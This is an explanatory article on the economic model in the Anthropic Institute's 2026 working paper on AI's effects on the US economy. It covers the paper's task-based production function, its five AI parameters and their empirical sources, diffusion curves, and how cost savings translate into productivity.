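# The Economic Model in the Anthropic Institute's "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" (2026)

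## What the paper asks and the economics it relies on

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) is a working paper by Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory on how AI could change the US economy between 2026 and the start of 2030. Its core is a mathematical model that turns a user's assumptions about AI, such as how much work it can do and how often firms use it, into paths for output, wages, unemployment and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, released the paper on 9 September 2026 as its Working Paper 2026-02. Version 1.0 of an online scenario explorer, released with the paper, lets anyone change the assumptions and see the results.

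"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" aims to make forecasts of AI's economic effects comparable. Korinek and colleagues point out that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude, and that forecasts of its effect on jobs range from negligible to catastrophic. But many of the forecasters use different frameworks. If one economist expects AI to add 1 percent to output and another expects 30, a reader can't easily tell whether they disagree about the technology, about how fast companies will adopt it, or only about which equations to use. Running everyone's assumptions through the same equations removes the last source of disagreement. Korinek and colleagues say the remaining disagreement is about "a few measurable parameters," such as the share of tasks AI can do or the time a displaced worker needs to find a new job.

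So every result is an if-then statement. The authors attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They only note that AI experts tend to project a faster spread of the technology than economists do, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). McCrory told Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, that scenarios let people plan and that people still have some influence over which one occurs.

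(A common framework has a price, which is that it can only hold the disagreements it has a dial for. As Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, noted, the model works out GDP purely from the supply side, without asking whether anyone can afford to buy the output. Somebody whose main worry is that layoffs would choke off consumer spending can't express that worry by moving a parameter.)

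### Authors and reviewers

Korinek and Jones are academics on leave, Korinek from the University of Virginia and Jones from Stanford. Anthropic hired Korinek to lead its work on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Jones also co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. The Anthropic Institute is closely tied to the company. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it, and Anthropic credits him with providing direction throughout the project on *What will our economic future look like?*, the page that hosts the explorer. Korinek and Jones used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a research and writing assistant. They say the views are their own and not necessarily those of Anthropic or the Institute.

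It isn't clear that Anthropic has a single view for the paper to depart from. In July, Fortune (2026) described the company as holding two positions, with McCrory insisting that the disruption to jobs had not shown up yet and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that it was coming fast.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in how people see AI's effects. It also plans to use this model when it chooses which labor-market research to fund and which policies to propose. Readers' best protection is that the model's assumptions are public. Tabarrok (2026) praised the paper for this openness in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, then used the explorer's code to extend the run to ten years and check an argument of his own.

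Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Pascual Restrepo and Ben Moll, commented on an early draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several argued that AI may raise the return to capital, so that more of the gains go to its owners, and several that wages in the most affected occupations may diverge from wages elsewhere. Both effects were added to the model's equations in response. Other objections remain unresolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some saw the most extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt that the mildest one understates what the data already show. More than one suspected that the paper underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

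A name on that list implies little, as Moll's example shows. The model's treatment of capital supply comes from a 2022 paper he wrote with Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo. Yet Nolan reported that Moll and Alex Imas have since dismissed predictions of double-digit GDP growth in the next decade, and growth in the extreme scenario does reach double digits. Moll's objections don't strictly contradict the model. He argues that the inputs won't take the values in that scenario, since automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has. He also questions whether demand could absorb all the new output, which the model doesn't address.

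### The economic quantities

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The figures here are all net of inflation.

Everything an economy produces becomes someone's income, and the model divides that income into two shares. The labor share goes to workers as pay, and the capital share goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and computers. Korinek and colleagues start with a labor share of 60 percent and a capital share of 40 percent, the conventional values for the United States. Other measures give a lower labor share, such as the record-low 53 percent that Brown reports for the second quarter of 2026, so the gap between 60 and 53 percent is not evidence that AI reduced the labor share.

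The labor share of output can fall without workers' total pay falling. Suppose an economy produces 100 and its workers receive 60. If output rises to 125 while the labor share drops to 48 percent, workers still receive 60. Tabarrok builds his whole commentary around this point because headlines about a falling labor share can lead people to conclude that pay is falling too.

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain. Economists calculate it by subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income, from the growth of output. For example, an economy's output might grow 2 percent a year while its labor force grows 0.33 percent and its capital stock grows 2 percent. If labor receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, labor accounts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 points of the growth and capital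 for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth, which means people are getting more out of the same inputs.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that goes with a 1 percent change in another. For example, the paper sets the elasticity of capital supply at 3, so if the rental rate (the yearly price of using a unit of capital) is 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI, the capital stock is 3 percent larger. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5, so when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, people buy only about 5 percent more of it. Because this elasticity is below 1, they spend less on the task in total.

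The change from one number to another in log points is the difference between their natural logarithms. For small changes this is close to the ordinary percentage change (0.02 log points is a 2.02 percent rise), but for large changes the two differ noticeably. In the paper's substantial scenario, AI raises productivity on a piece of work by 0.45 log points, which multiplies it by e^0.45 ≈ 1.57, a rise of 57 percent. The cost of that work then falls to e^−0.45 ≈ 0.64 of what it was, a drop of 36 percent. The rise and the drop are different percentages but the same size in log points, and successive changes in log points can be added together.

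### The economy without AI

Most of the paper's results are comparisons with an economy that never gets AI, here called the no-AI path. The authors assume that this economy grows steadily. The ideas stock, which is the accumulated knowledge that makes all labor more productive, grows 1.67 percent a year, and the labor force grows 0.33 percent. Output per worker and the wage rise with the ideas stock, so GDP grows 1.67 + 0.33 = 2 percent a year.

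Korinek and colleagues set both inputs to fit other growth rates rather than forecasting them independently. They based the first on postwar TFP growth of about 1 percent a year. Ideas in the model improve only labor, which earns 60 percent of income, so the first input is 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 percent. They chose the second so that GDP growth would be 2 percent, and it is close to official labor-force projections of about 0.4 percent.

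On this path, the labor share stays at 60 percent and unemployment stays at 3.8 percent of the labor force. The rental rate of capital stays at 11.5 percent a year, of which 5 points cover depreciation, leaving owners a net return of 6.5 percent. Because capital's 40 percent share of income and its rental rate are both constant, the capital stock must grow at the same 2 percent a year as GDP, and it is always worth about 0.4 / 0.115 ≈ 3.5 years of output.

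In dollars, going by the figures Brown charted from Anthropic's data, GDP without AI goes from $30.98 trillion in January 2026 to $33.56 trillion in January 2030. (The 2 percent is a log growth rate. Four years of it make 0.08, and 30.98 × e^0.08 = 33.56.)

In the paper, "2030" means the start of January 2030, so a growth rate "in 2030" covers calendar 2029. The three scenarios start from the same values for AI's reach and use in mid-2026, so they have only three and a half years to diverge.

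If GDP were 5 percent above the no-AI path in January 2030, it would be $35.2 trillion instead of $33.6 trillion. The convention is easier to misread for wages. A wage 5 percent below the no-AI path in January 2030 is still slightly higher than in mid-2026, because the path rises about 6 percent over those three and a half years. A few results don't follow the convention. The authors report the labor share and unemployment as levels, and employment in the occupations that AI affects as a change since mid-2026.

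Because the results are measured as gaps from a path without AI, they are fairly insensitive to the assumption that GDP would grow 2 percent a year on that path. But nobody will ever observe that path. If growth without AI would really have been 1.8 percent, GDP in January 2030 would be 0.8 percent below the assumed path for reasons unrelated to AI. That is half the entire AI effect in the modest scenario, so an error of this size could easily hide that effect, though it would not hide the effect in the extreme scenario.

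### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The model describes work by tasks rather than jobs. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse, whose job continues even as AI changes the tasks in it. The nurse's day includes doing rounds, drawing blood, charting vital signs and ordering supplies. AI can't bathe a patient, but it might help the nurse write discharge instructions, and it might take over the charting completely. It could also give the nurse a new task, such as reviewing an AI's proposed care plan.

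Economists have used this task-based approach for some decades. Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) supplied the formal structure, and David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) described occupations by the tasks they consist of. The model takes two more elements from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018). The first is a rule for dividing tasks between capital and labor. Tasks are ranked by how good capital is at them compared with labor, and capital does every task above some threshold because it is cheaper there. The second is renewal, in which new tasks for workers arrive as old, already automated ones drop out. The approach is useful for studying AI because it lets one technology raise output and take work away from people at the same time, and the two effects can differ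 in size.

Korinek and colleagues sort all of this work into two groups. Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers and which the explorer labels knowledge work. AI affects these occupations directly, and affects all others, from construction to food service, only through the rest of the economy. The sorting is coarse and produces some oddities. For example, the official classification they use puts registered nurses in the cognitive group, although the explorer also lists nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into.

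The model starts from five assumptions about AI: how much work it affects, how often people use it for that work, how much it saves each time, how much of that use is outright automation, and how many new tasks appear for workers. The first three determine how much productivity rises. The last two, along with how readily the economy can add machines and computing power, determine how the gain is divided between wages and capital income. Output and wages then determine an employment target for each group of occupations, which is the number of people it would employ if workers could move freely at one common wage. The target falls for cognitive occupations and rises for all others. Because workers can't move freely and cognitive wages adjust slowly, firms lay people off, and unemployment builds up while those workers search for jobs, many of them in occupations they don't know. AI also has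 a smaller effect through research. The research budget is the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a larger economy pays for more research, and the resulting ideas make labor a little more productive.

The results are dramatic largely because the horizon is short. In a standard model of this kind, capital eventually expands until its return is back to normal, and the productivity gains go to workers, who all earn a single wage that is typically higher than before. Three and a half years is too short for this adjustment, and both the extra income of capital owners and the unemployment arise before it is complete.

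The authors run the chain for three sets of assumptions, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. The sets differ in how fast AI's abilities and use advance and in how disruptive a given amount of AI is for workers. In the explorer, a user can set these two factors independently, pairing fast progress with mild disruption or the reverse.

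## The five assumptions that describe AI

The model's basic unit of work is the task instance. Korinek and colleagues define a task as a type of work and a task instance as a single performance of it. For the nurse in Anthropic's explorer, charting vital signs is a task, and charting one patient's vital signs at noon on Tuesday is an instance. Nurses across the country perform millions of such instances.

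The model uses instances because AI doesn't take over a task everywhere at once. Some wards chart with AI while others still chart by hand. Korinek and colleagues treat the two as separate products with separate prices, and they assume that buyers switch between them no more readily than between unrelated tasks (the elasticity is 0.5 in both cases). Taken literally, this means AI charting is no better a substitute for hand charting than a blood draw is. It seems more natural to treat them as close substitutes, in which case cheap AI charting would quickly drive out hand charting. That can't happen in the model, because whoever runs it decides in advance how far AI use spreads.

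Some tasks matter more than others, so "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" weights each one by the pay workers earned for it in 2024, which it treats as the last year before the use of large language models spread. Five assumptions then describe how AI affects this work.

### Reach, use and gain

The affected mass, m, is the share of the economy's labor tasks that AI affects at all. Drafting discharge instructions counts toward it, because AI can help with that. Bathing a patient doesn't. All such work lies in the cognitive occupations, with 62.4 percent of workers, so m can never exceed 0.624. Dividing m by that ceiling turns it into a share of cognitive work. The substantial scenario's 0.30, for example, is 0.30 / 0.624 = 48 percent of cognitive work, and so the explorer describes AI in that scenario as capable of doing half of all knowledge work. (Strictly, m is a share of pay and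 62.4 percent is a share of employment. The two coincide in the model because everyone starts out on the same wage. Actual cognitive jobs pay more on average, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher.)

The diffusion share, d, is the fraction of instances of affected tasks that people perform with AI. If nurses use AI for four of every ten sets of discharge instructions, d for that task is 0.40. An AI company's announcement that its newest model can do a new kind of work is about m. A hospital that bans the software keeps d low regardless of what the model can do.

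The gain per instance, a, is the fall in the cost of an instance performed with AI, in log points. A high d does not imply a high a, though heavy use and large savings are easy to confuse. If a nurse uses AI to draft every set of discharge instructions but spends almost as long checking each draft as she once spent writing it, d is 1 and a is close to zero.

Multiplying m by d gives the share of all task instances that AI performs or helps a worker perform. In January 2030 this share is 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent in the modest scenario, 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent in the substantial one and 0.50 × 0.60 = 30 percent in the extreme one. Because m and d always enter the model as this product, somebody who expects very capable AI that few people use (m = 0.50, d = 0.24) gets nearly the same results for 2030 as somebody who expects less capable AI that more people use (m = 0.30, d = 0.40).

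Multiplying again by a gives mda, the cost saving averaged over all of the economy's labor tasks, including those that don't use AI. In the substantial scenario it is 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054. This average is small, even though the saving is large each time people use AI, because most work is still done without it.

### Automation, augmentation and new tasks

The other two assumptions determine whether a human still has the work. The automation share, ψ, is the fraction of AI-performed instances done without a worker. The rest are augmented, meaning a worker does them with AI's help. In the nurse's case, charting is automated and discharge instructions are augmented.

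Suppose one set of discharge instructions and one instance of charting each used to take $10 of the nurse's time, and the gain is 0.45, as in the substantial scenario. At unchanged wages and rental rates, each now costs about $6.40. For the discharge instructions, the $6.40 pays the nurse for the shorter time they now take. For the charting, all of it goes to the owners of the computers and software. The saving is $3.60 in both cases because Korinek and colleagues assume that a is the same for both forms.

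The reinstatement ratio, ρ, is the amount of new work for people that appears per unit of work automated. For example, the nurse might have to check how well an AI triages patients, a task no nurse did before. A new task like this adds to her work, whereas augmentation makes an old task quicker and can leave her with less to do. In the model, new tasks come only from automation, so if AI only augmented people, ψ would be zero and no new tasks would appear, whatever the value of ρ.

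The net loss of labor tasks is therefore (1 − ρ) × ψ × md. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 0.75 × 12 = 9 percent of the economy's labor tasks and a quarter as many new ones appear (2.25 percent), so the net loss is 6.75 percent. The same calculation gives 1 percent in the modest scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one. AI performs 7.5 times as many instances in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net loss of tasks is 27 times as large because the extreme scenario also has more automation and no new tasks.

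### From mid-2026 to 2030

| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass (m) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per instance (a) | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
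| Share of instances AI performs (md) | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| That share times the gain (mda) | 0.004 / 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.240 |

(Where the mid-2026 column has three numbers, they belong to the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios in that order.)

Between the two dates, m and d follow logistic curves, which are S-shaped. They rise slowly at first, fastest when they are halfway to their ceiling, and slowly again as they approach it. For diffusion, where the ceiling is 1, the formula is

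d(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t_d))),

where κ sets the speed and t_d is the date at which the curve reaches one half. The formula for m is the same with 0.624 in place of the 1 on top.

The speed κ is easiest to work out from the odds, which are the instances performed with AI divided by those performed without it. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the odds grow by the same percentage every year. In mid-2026 d is 0.10, so the odds are 1 to 9. In the substantial scenario d reaches 0.40 three and a half years later, so the odds are 2 to 3, six times as high. Therefore κ = ln 6 / 3.5 = 0.51, and the odds grow about 67 percent a year. They grow about 26 percent a year in the modest scenario and more than double every year in the extreme scenario.

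The same formulas show that the scenarios diverge late. In January 2028 AI performs about 2 percent of task instances in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. By January 2030 the figures are 4, 12 and 30 percent. In the extreme scenario diffusion is fastest around the middle of 2029, within the twelve months used to measure growth "in 2030." If diffusion reached the same level a year earlier and then flattened out, GDP would be the same but the measured growth rate would be lower.

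The gain per instance follows a straight line, staying at 0.30 in the modest scenario and rising by 0.028 a year in the substantial scenario and by 0.10 a year in the extreme one. In mid-2026, the scenarios have the same m and d but already differ in the gain per instance. They also differ in ψ and ρ at that point, because both are constant within each scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 90 percent of the instances it performs, even at the start, which is more than current data suggest. This has little effect early on, when AI performs only 1.4 percent of all instances.

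The mid-2026 measurements of m and d have little influence on the results for 2030, because the 2030 values are chosen separately from these measurements. If m were really 0.20 today, the substantial scenario would still reach 0.30, but along a flatter path with slower growth at the end. The measurements are therefore mainly useful for judging whether the 2030 values are plausible.

### What the data show about reach

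The starting value of m comes from records of how people use Claude. In a 2026 research note for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory scored each occupation's "observed exposure," the share of working time that goes to tasks with significant work-related use of Claude. Use that only assists a worker counts half. The score averages 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 in all others. Weighting these averages by employment gives 0.624 × 0.22 + 0.376 × 0.01 = 0.14. Korinek and colleagues call this figure conservative because assistive use counts half, tasks with little use count as zero, and the data date from late 2025.

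The affected mass, m, is supposed to describe what AI can do, but its starting value of 0.14 measures what people do with it. Measured that way, m would rise as people tried AI on more of their tasks, even if AI stopped improving. The 2030 values are based instead on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks a language model could feasibly speed up. The paper uses 0.2 for the low end of what those ratings allow, 0.3 for the middle and 0.5 for near the high end. But Eloundou's group first circulated the ratings in 2023. If the ratings were right, language models could already have helped with much of this work then, and part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.3 comes from the change of measure.

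This makes m and d less distinct than their definitions suggest. The effect is limited because only their product matters, but it means the path of m can't be read as a forecast of AI capability.

A second problem is that Claude is one of several AI assistants, and its users are unusual. The authors acknowledge that their measure is a proxy for AI use rather than a census of it. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) tested how much the choice of platform matters. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment but produce 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but produce 0.7 percent of conversations.

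Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's score in several versions, changing only which platform's conversations went into it. They used these and other platform-based scores, ten in all, with census survey data covering 13.1 million person-years to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.9 depending on the score. Within the composite score, the estimated effect had opposite signs for Claude's consumer and enterprise channels. When they reweighted the Anthropic-based score to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same reweighting shrank the estimate for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users look more like the workforce, by 42 percent.

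These problems are serious for anyone who uses Claude data to rank occupations, but less so for this model, which uses only the average level of exposure and a division of the workforce into two groups. Reweighting moved customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of Yin and Ogut's list, in place of statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. All six jobs are in the model's cognitive group, so the changes in ranking are almost entirely within a group that the model treats as uniform.

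The average could still be wrong, and is probably too low, as the authors say. Yin and Ogut cite survey work by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which the 5 percent of tasks with the most generative AI use account for 19 percent of all such use. In data from chat logs, the top 5 percent of tasks account for 57 percent. If real use is that much more spread out than the logs indicate, a measure that gives zero to tasks with little use will miss many of them. Claude use can stand in for AI use to estimate roughly how much cognitive work AI reaches, but not to identify which cognitive workers it reaches.

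### What the data show about use

The starting value of d draws on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks US firms about AI every two weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a special supplement to the survey in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and firms' answers implied that this share would reach 22 percent within six months. Weighted by employment, the share using AI was 32 percent, because large firms use it more.

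None of these figures is a diffusion share. A firm counts as a user even if only its marketing department uses AI, to draft some advertisements. According to the trade publication TechInformed, 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in only one to three functions, and nearly 65 percent of those whose workers used generative AI limited it to one to three types of task. Korinek and colleagues therefore set d at 0.10, well below the firm figures. This value is a judgment, since no survey measures d directly.

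Other surveys give much higher adoption figures. TechInformed reported a Federal Reserve comparison in which 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are compatible with the Census figure of 18 percent because they count workers, while the Census counts firms. The worker survey also gives a rough check on d. If 41 percent of workers use AI and d is 0.10, the average user uses AI for about a quarter of the work it could help with. The true fraction would be even lower if, as seems likely, AI users also have the most work that suits it. That is believable for someone who opens a chatbot a few times a day, but it looks low for a programmer who works with a coding agent all day, and such people are a growing share of users.

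The Census series can be used to track d, but a jump around November 2025 is partly due to a change in the survey question. The question had asked about AI use in "producing goods or services" until the bureau broadened it to any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes.

"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" assumes a value of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 for 2030. It notes that workers adopted language models quickly, which would support even higher values, but that earlier technologies usually spread far more slowly.

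### What a single use saves

The starting gains of 0.30 to 0.45 raise productivity by 35 to 57 percent on each instance. Korinek and colleagues base them on field trials and on firms that use AI intensively.

In the best-known trial, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour on average. That is 0.14 log points, less than half of even the modest scenario's value of 0.30. One reason to assume a higher value than the trial found is that its average includes conversations where agents ignored the AI's suggestions. Another is that the assistant ran on a model from before ChatGPT. But the trial alone doesn't support a value as high as 0.30.

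The higher values rely on more recent evidence from software. One source is a December 2025 report on how Anthropic's own staff work with AI, which is an extremely favorable setting. Another is a 2026 study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Luming Yang, which covers several generations of AI coding tools and distinguishes writing code from shipping it. The distinction matters because a should measure the saving on finished work. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may not release software twice as fast, since somebody still has to review and test it.

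Estimates from Claude conversations are far larger, at 1.6 log points, which would mean finishing a task in a fifth of the time. Korinek and colleagues use roughly a quarter of that gain. The discount is reasonable because a conversation log doesn't record the time a person later spends checking or fixing the answer, though nobody knows how big the discount should be. In the extreme scenario, *a* reaches 0.80 by 2030, half of what the conversation-based estimates imply for 2025.

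### Who decides how much AI automates

The evidence for the automation share comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The reports count a conversation as automation when the user hands over the job and Claude carries it out. In the September 2025 report, automation made up about 50 percent of use on the Claude.ai website and 77 percent of use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software through its API. The modest scenario's 0.50 and the substantial scenario's 0.75 are close to these two numbers. The extreme scenario uses 0.90 to represent a world in which most AI use is by agents that work largely on their own.

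Delegating a job in a conversation isn't the same as automating it in the model's sense. A marketing manager who gets a blog post from a single prompt has delegated the writing, but she still chose the topic and will read the result. Because she remains involved, she still earns some of the pay for the post, and counting it as fully automated overstates ψ.

The logs can mislead in the other direction too. In September 2026 the economist Jason Furman asked McCrory whether an AI that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory answered that it was both, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). The AI would augment Furman and displace the assistant. A log of the conversation would show a professor working with an AI, but not the assistant it displaced. Yin and Ogut point out more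 generally that usage data capture augmentation among a platform's users better than they capture the replacement of people who don't use it.

Bonney and colleagues found in the Census data that 66 percent of firms report using AI to augment tasks and only 2 percent report having reduced employment. ψ could still be high. With AI performing 1.4 percent of task instances, even a ψ of 0.90 would automate less than 1.3 percent of the economy's labor tasks, and few firms would cut jobs over that. More tellingly, employment fell at firms that had built AI into their business functions and operations, while workers' own use of AI for their tasks was not linked to a decline once the researchers controlled for the other two uses. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the automation share depends on how a firm sets AI up.

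The model excludes that possibility. Korinek and colleagues assume that the technology determines whether AI automates or augments an instance, and that "firms take this as given." A firm can save on charting only by having AI do it alone, and on discharge instructions only by having a nurse do them with AI. Its one alternative is to return an automated instance to an unaided worker, which would save money only if capital became so expensive relative to labor that it wiped out the whole gain from automation. That doesn't come close to happening even in the extreme scenario, where the rental rate in 2030 is about 0.15 log points above its no-AI path and the cognitive wage is about 0.12 below its own. The combined shift of 0.27 is far less than the gain of 0.80.

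The newer Index data fit this assumption badly. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided by itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in its chat products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points when both products ran on Anthropic's Sonnet model, so a better model doesn't fully explain it.

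The comparison can't show whether Claude Code makes delegation easier or people who like to delegate choose Claude Code. Either way, the same AI does the same kind of work with different amounts of human involvement, and the people who buy and use it help decide how much. Firms also choose which product to use, which weakens any defense of the assumption that counts the product as part of the technology.

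If firms could choose between automation and augmentation, the model's prices would give them a reason to keep workers. Both save the same amount at the start. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, capital has become more expensive and cognitive workers cheaper, so an automated instance costs about 30 percent more than an augmented one. A hospital with both options would choose a nurse with AI over AI alone. Real firms might still automate if they found that it saved more than augmentation. But a fixed ψ rules out any shift toward augmentation as cognitive wages fall. Such a shift would soften the extreme scenario, so leaving it out is a bigger limitation than the imprecise measurement of ψ today.

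AI developers may also have some influence. At the same Harvard event, held two weeks after the paper came out, McCrory said that his team wants to test whether Anthropic can "operationalize directed technical change," which means deliberately steering innovation toward complementing workers instead of replacing them. He said he didn't know whether this was possible. His remarks don't strictly contradict the paper he co-wrote, since a hospital might have no control over the AI available to it even if Anthropic does. But they show that he thinks a company might be able to change ψ, and the scenarios are best read with that possibility in mind.

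McCrory also spoke of trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest in such decisions. The model isn't much use for assessing them because it assigns the same gain to automation and augmentation, so steering AI toward augmentation appears to reduce productivity hardly at all. A company would mainly want to know whether that is true before trying it.

### Whether new tasks appear

Of the five assumptions, the reinstatement ratio has the longest historical record, but its connection to AI is perhaps the weakest. In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo split past changes in the demand for labor into a part due to automation and a part due to new tasks. They inferred both parts from changes in labor's share of income within industries, rather than by counting tasks, and treated unexplained falls as automation and unexplained rises as new work. On this measure, the ratio was about 1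 between 1947 and 1987, meaning new tasks roughly kept pace with automation, and about 0.5 between 1987 and 2017.

Korinek and colleagues use the more recent figure, 0.5, for the modest scenario, then lower it to 0.25 and zero for the other two. So no scenario covers the possibility that AI creates new work as fast as postwar technology did. Anyone who thinks history favors workers will find even the modest scenario somewhat pessimistic on this point.

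The model's assumption about timing favors workers. Each new task appears together with the automation it offsets, and workers fill it immediately. In practice, new kinds of work often take a long time to develop, and the historical ratios are averages over thirty or forty years. A ρ of 0.5 could therefore be right for the 2030s and 2040s but too high for the three and a half years that the scenarios cover. This makes the extreme scenario's ρ of zero more plausible, because it requires only that very little new work appears before 2030, even if AI creates more later.

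## How AI use raises productivity

Going from cheaper tasks to higher output takes a rule for how tasks combine, which economists call a production function. Korinek and colleagues use one in which output, Y, depends on the quantity y_i of every task instance i:

Y = [Σ ω_i^(1/σ) × y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight ω_i is the share of all spending that went to instance i in 2024, and the weights add up to 1. They include the work that machines already did in 2024, so labor's tasks carry 60 percent of the total weight. The elasticity across tasks is σ. At the paper's value of 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

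Y = 1 / Σ (ω_i² / y_i)

Every instance adds a term to the denominator of this fraction, and a scarce instance (a small y_i) adds a large one. A shortage of one kind of work therefore holds output down no matter how plentiful everything else is.

Either labor or capital can produce an instance:

y_i = A × α_L,i × ℓ_i + α_K,i × k_i

Here ℓ_i and k_i are the labor and capital that go into the instance, the two α terms are how much a unit of each produces, and A is the ideas stock. Labor and capital are perfect substitutes within an instance, so the cheaper one gets the work. Competition pushes the price down to that cheaper cost:

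p_i = min{w / (A × α_L,i), r / α_K,i}

where w is the wage and r the rental rate. For example, a lawyer who earns $100 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour costs $50 per contract. If a computer and its software rent for $30 an hour and get through one contract in that time, capital does the review and the price is $30.

AI enters the model through the α terms. When AI augments a worker, it raises α_L by the gain per instance, *a*. When it automates an instance, it raises α_K by the amount that makes capital *a* log points cheaper than an unaided worker. The model takes this cost saving as an input rather than deriving it from the price of computing or the quality of the software.

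### Why cheaper tasks lose weight

Suppose a law firm spends $50 on reviewing contracts and $50 on meeting clients. AI cuts the cost of a review by three quarters, while the cost of a meeting and the firm's $100 budget stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks, σ, is 0.5, the firm buys 2.67 times as much review and 1.33 times as many meetings. It now spends $33 on review and $67 on meetings, and its output rises 78 percent.

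If the cost of review falls by another three quarters, output rises by only 44 percent, because review had already fallen to a third of the firm's spending. Meetings now take $80 of every $100. Even if review became free, output would rise to no more than four times its original level, with the whole $100 going to meetings.

Economists call tasks like these gross complements, meaning that σ is below 1. When one task gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks and the other task's share grows. If σ were exactly 1, review and meetings would each keep half of the budget. If σ were above 1, the firm would spend a growing share of its budget on review as review got cheaper, and further cuts in the cost of review would matter more instead of less.

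*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes complementary tasks as "weak links" because the scarcest task limits what everyone can produce. (Charles Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's paper.) *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer does very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

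### From cost savings to TFP

The simplest way to add up AI's cost savings is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It weights each percentage fall in cost by the share of spending it affects. Suppose an economy spends $100, of which $7.20 goes to work that AI will make cheaper. If the cost of that work falls by 1 percent, the same output costs 7.2 cents less, so productivity rises by about 0.072 percent. Buyers will also adjust their purchases slightly to the new prices, but this saves almost nothing more because they had already chosen the best mix at the old prices.

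The affected mass, m, is a share of workers' pay, and pay is 60 percent of all spending. Adding up the savings over all tasks gives

Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where Δ ln TFP is the gap from the no-AI path in log points. For the substantial scenario in January 2030 this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032.

That is a first-order approximation, accurate when the cost changes are small. In the substantial scenario AI cuts the cost of an instance by 36 percent, which isn't small. So the simulations use a formula that takes account of the shift in spending. Without the contribution from new ideas, and with σ at 0.5, it is

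Δ ln TFP = −2 × ln[1 − 0.6 × md × (1 − e^(−a/2))]

and it gives 0.029.

| January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on AI-performed instances, at pre-AI costs | 2.4% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| The same share after AI cuts their cost | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.8% |
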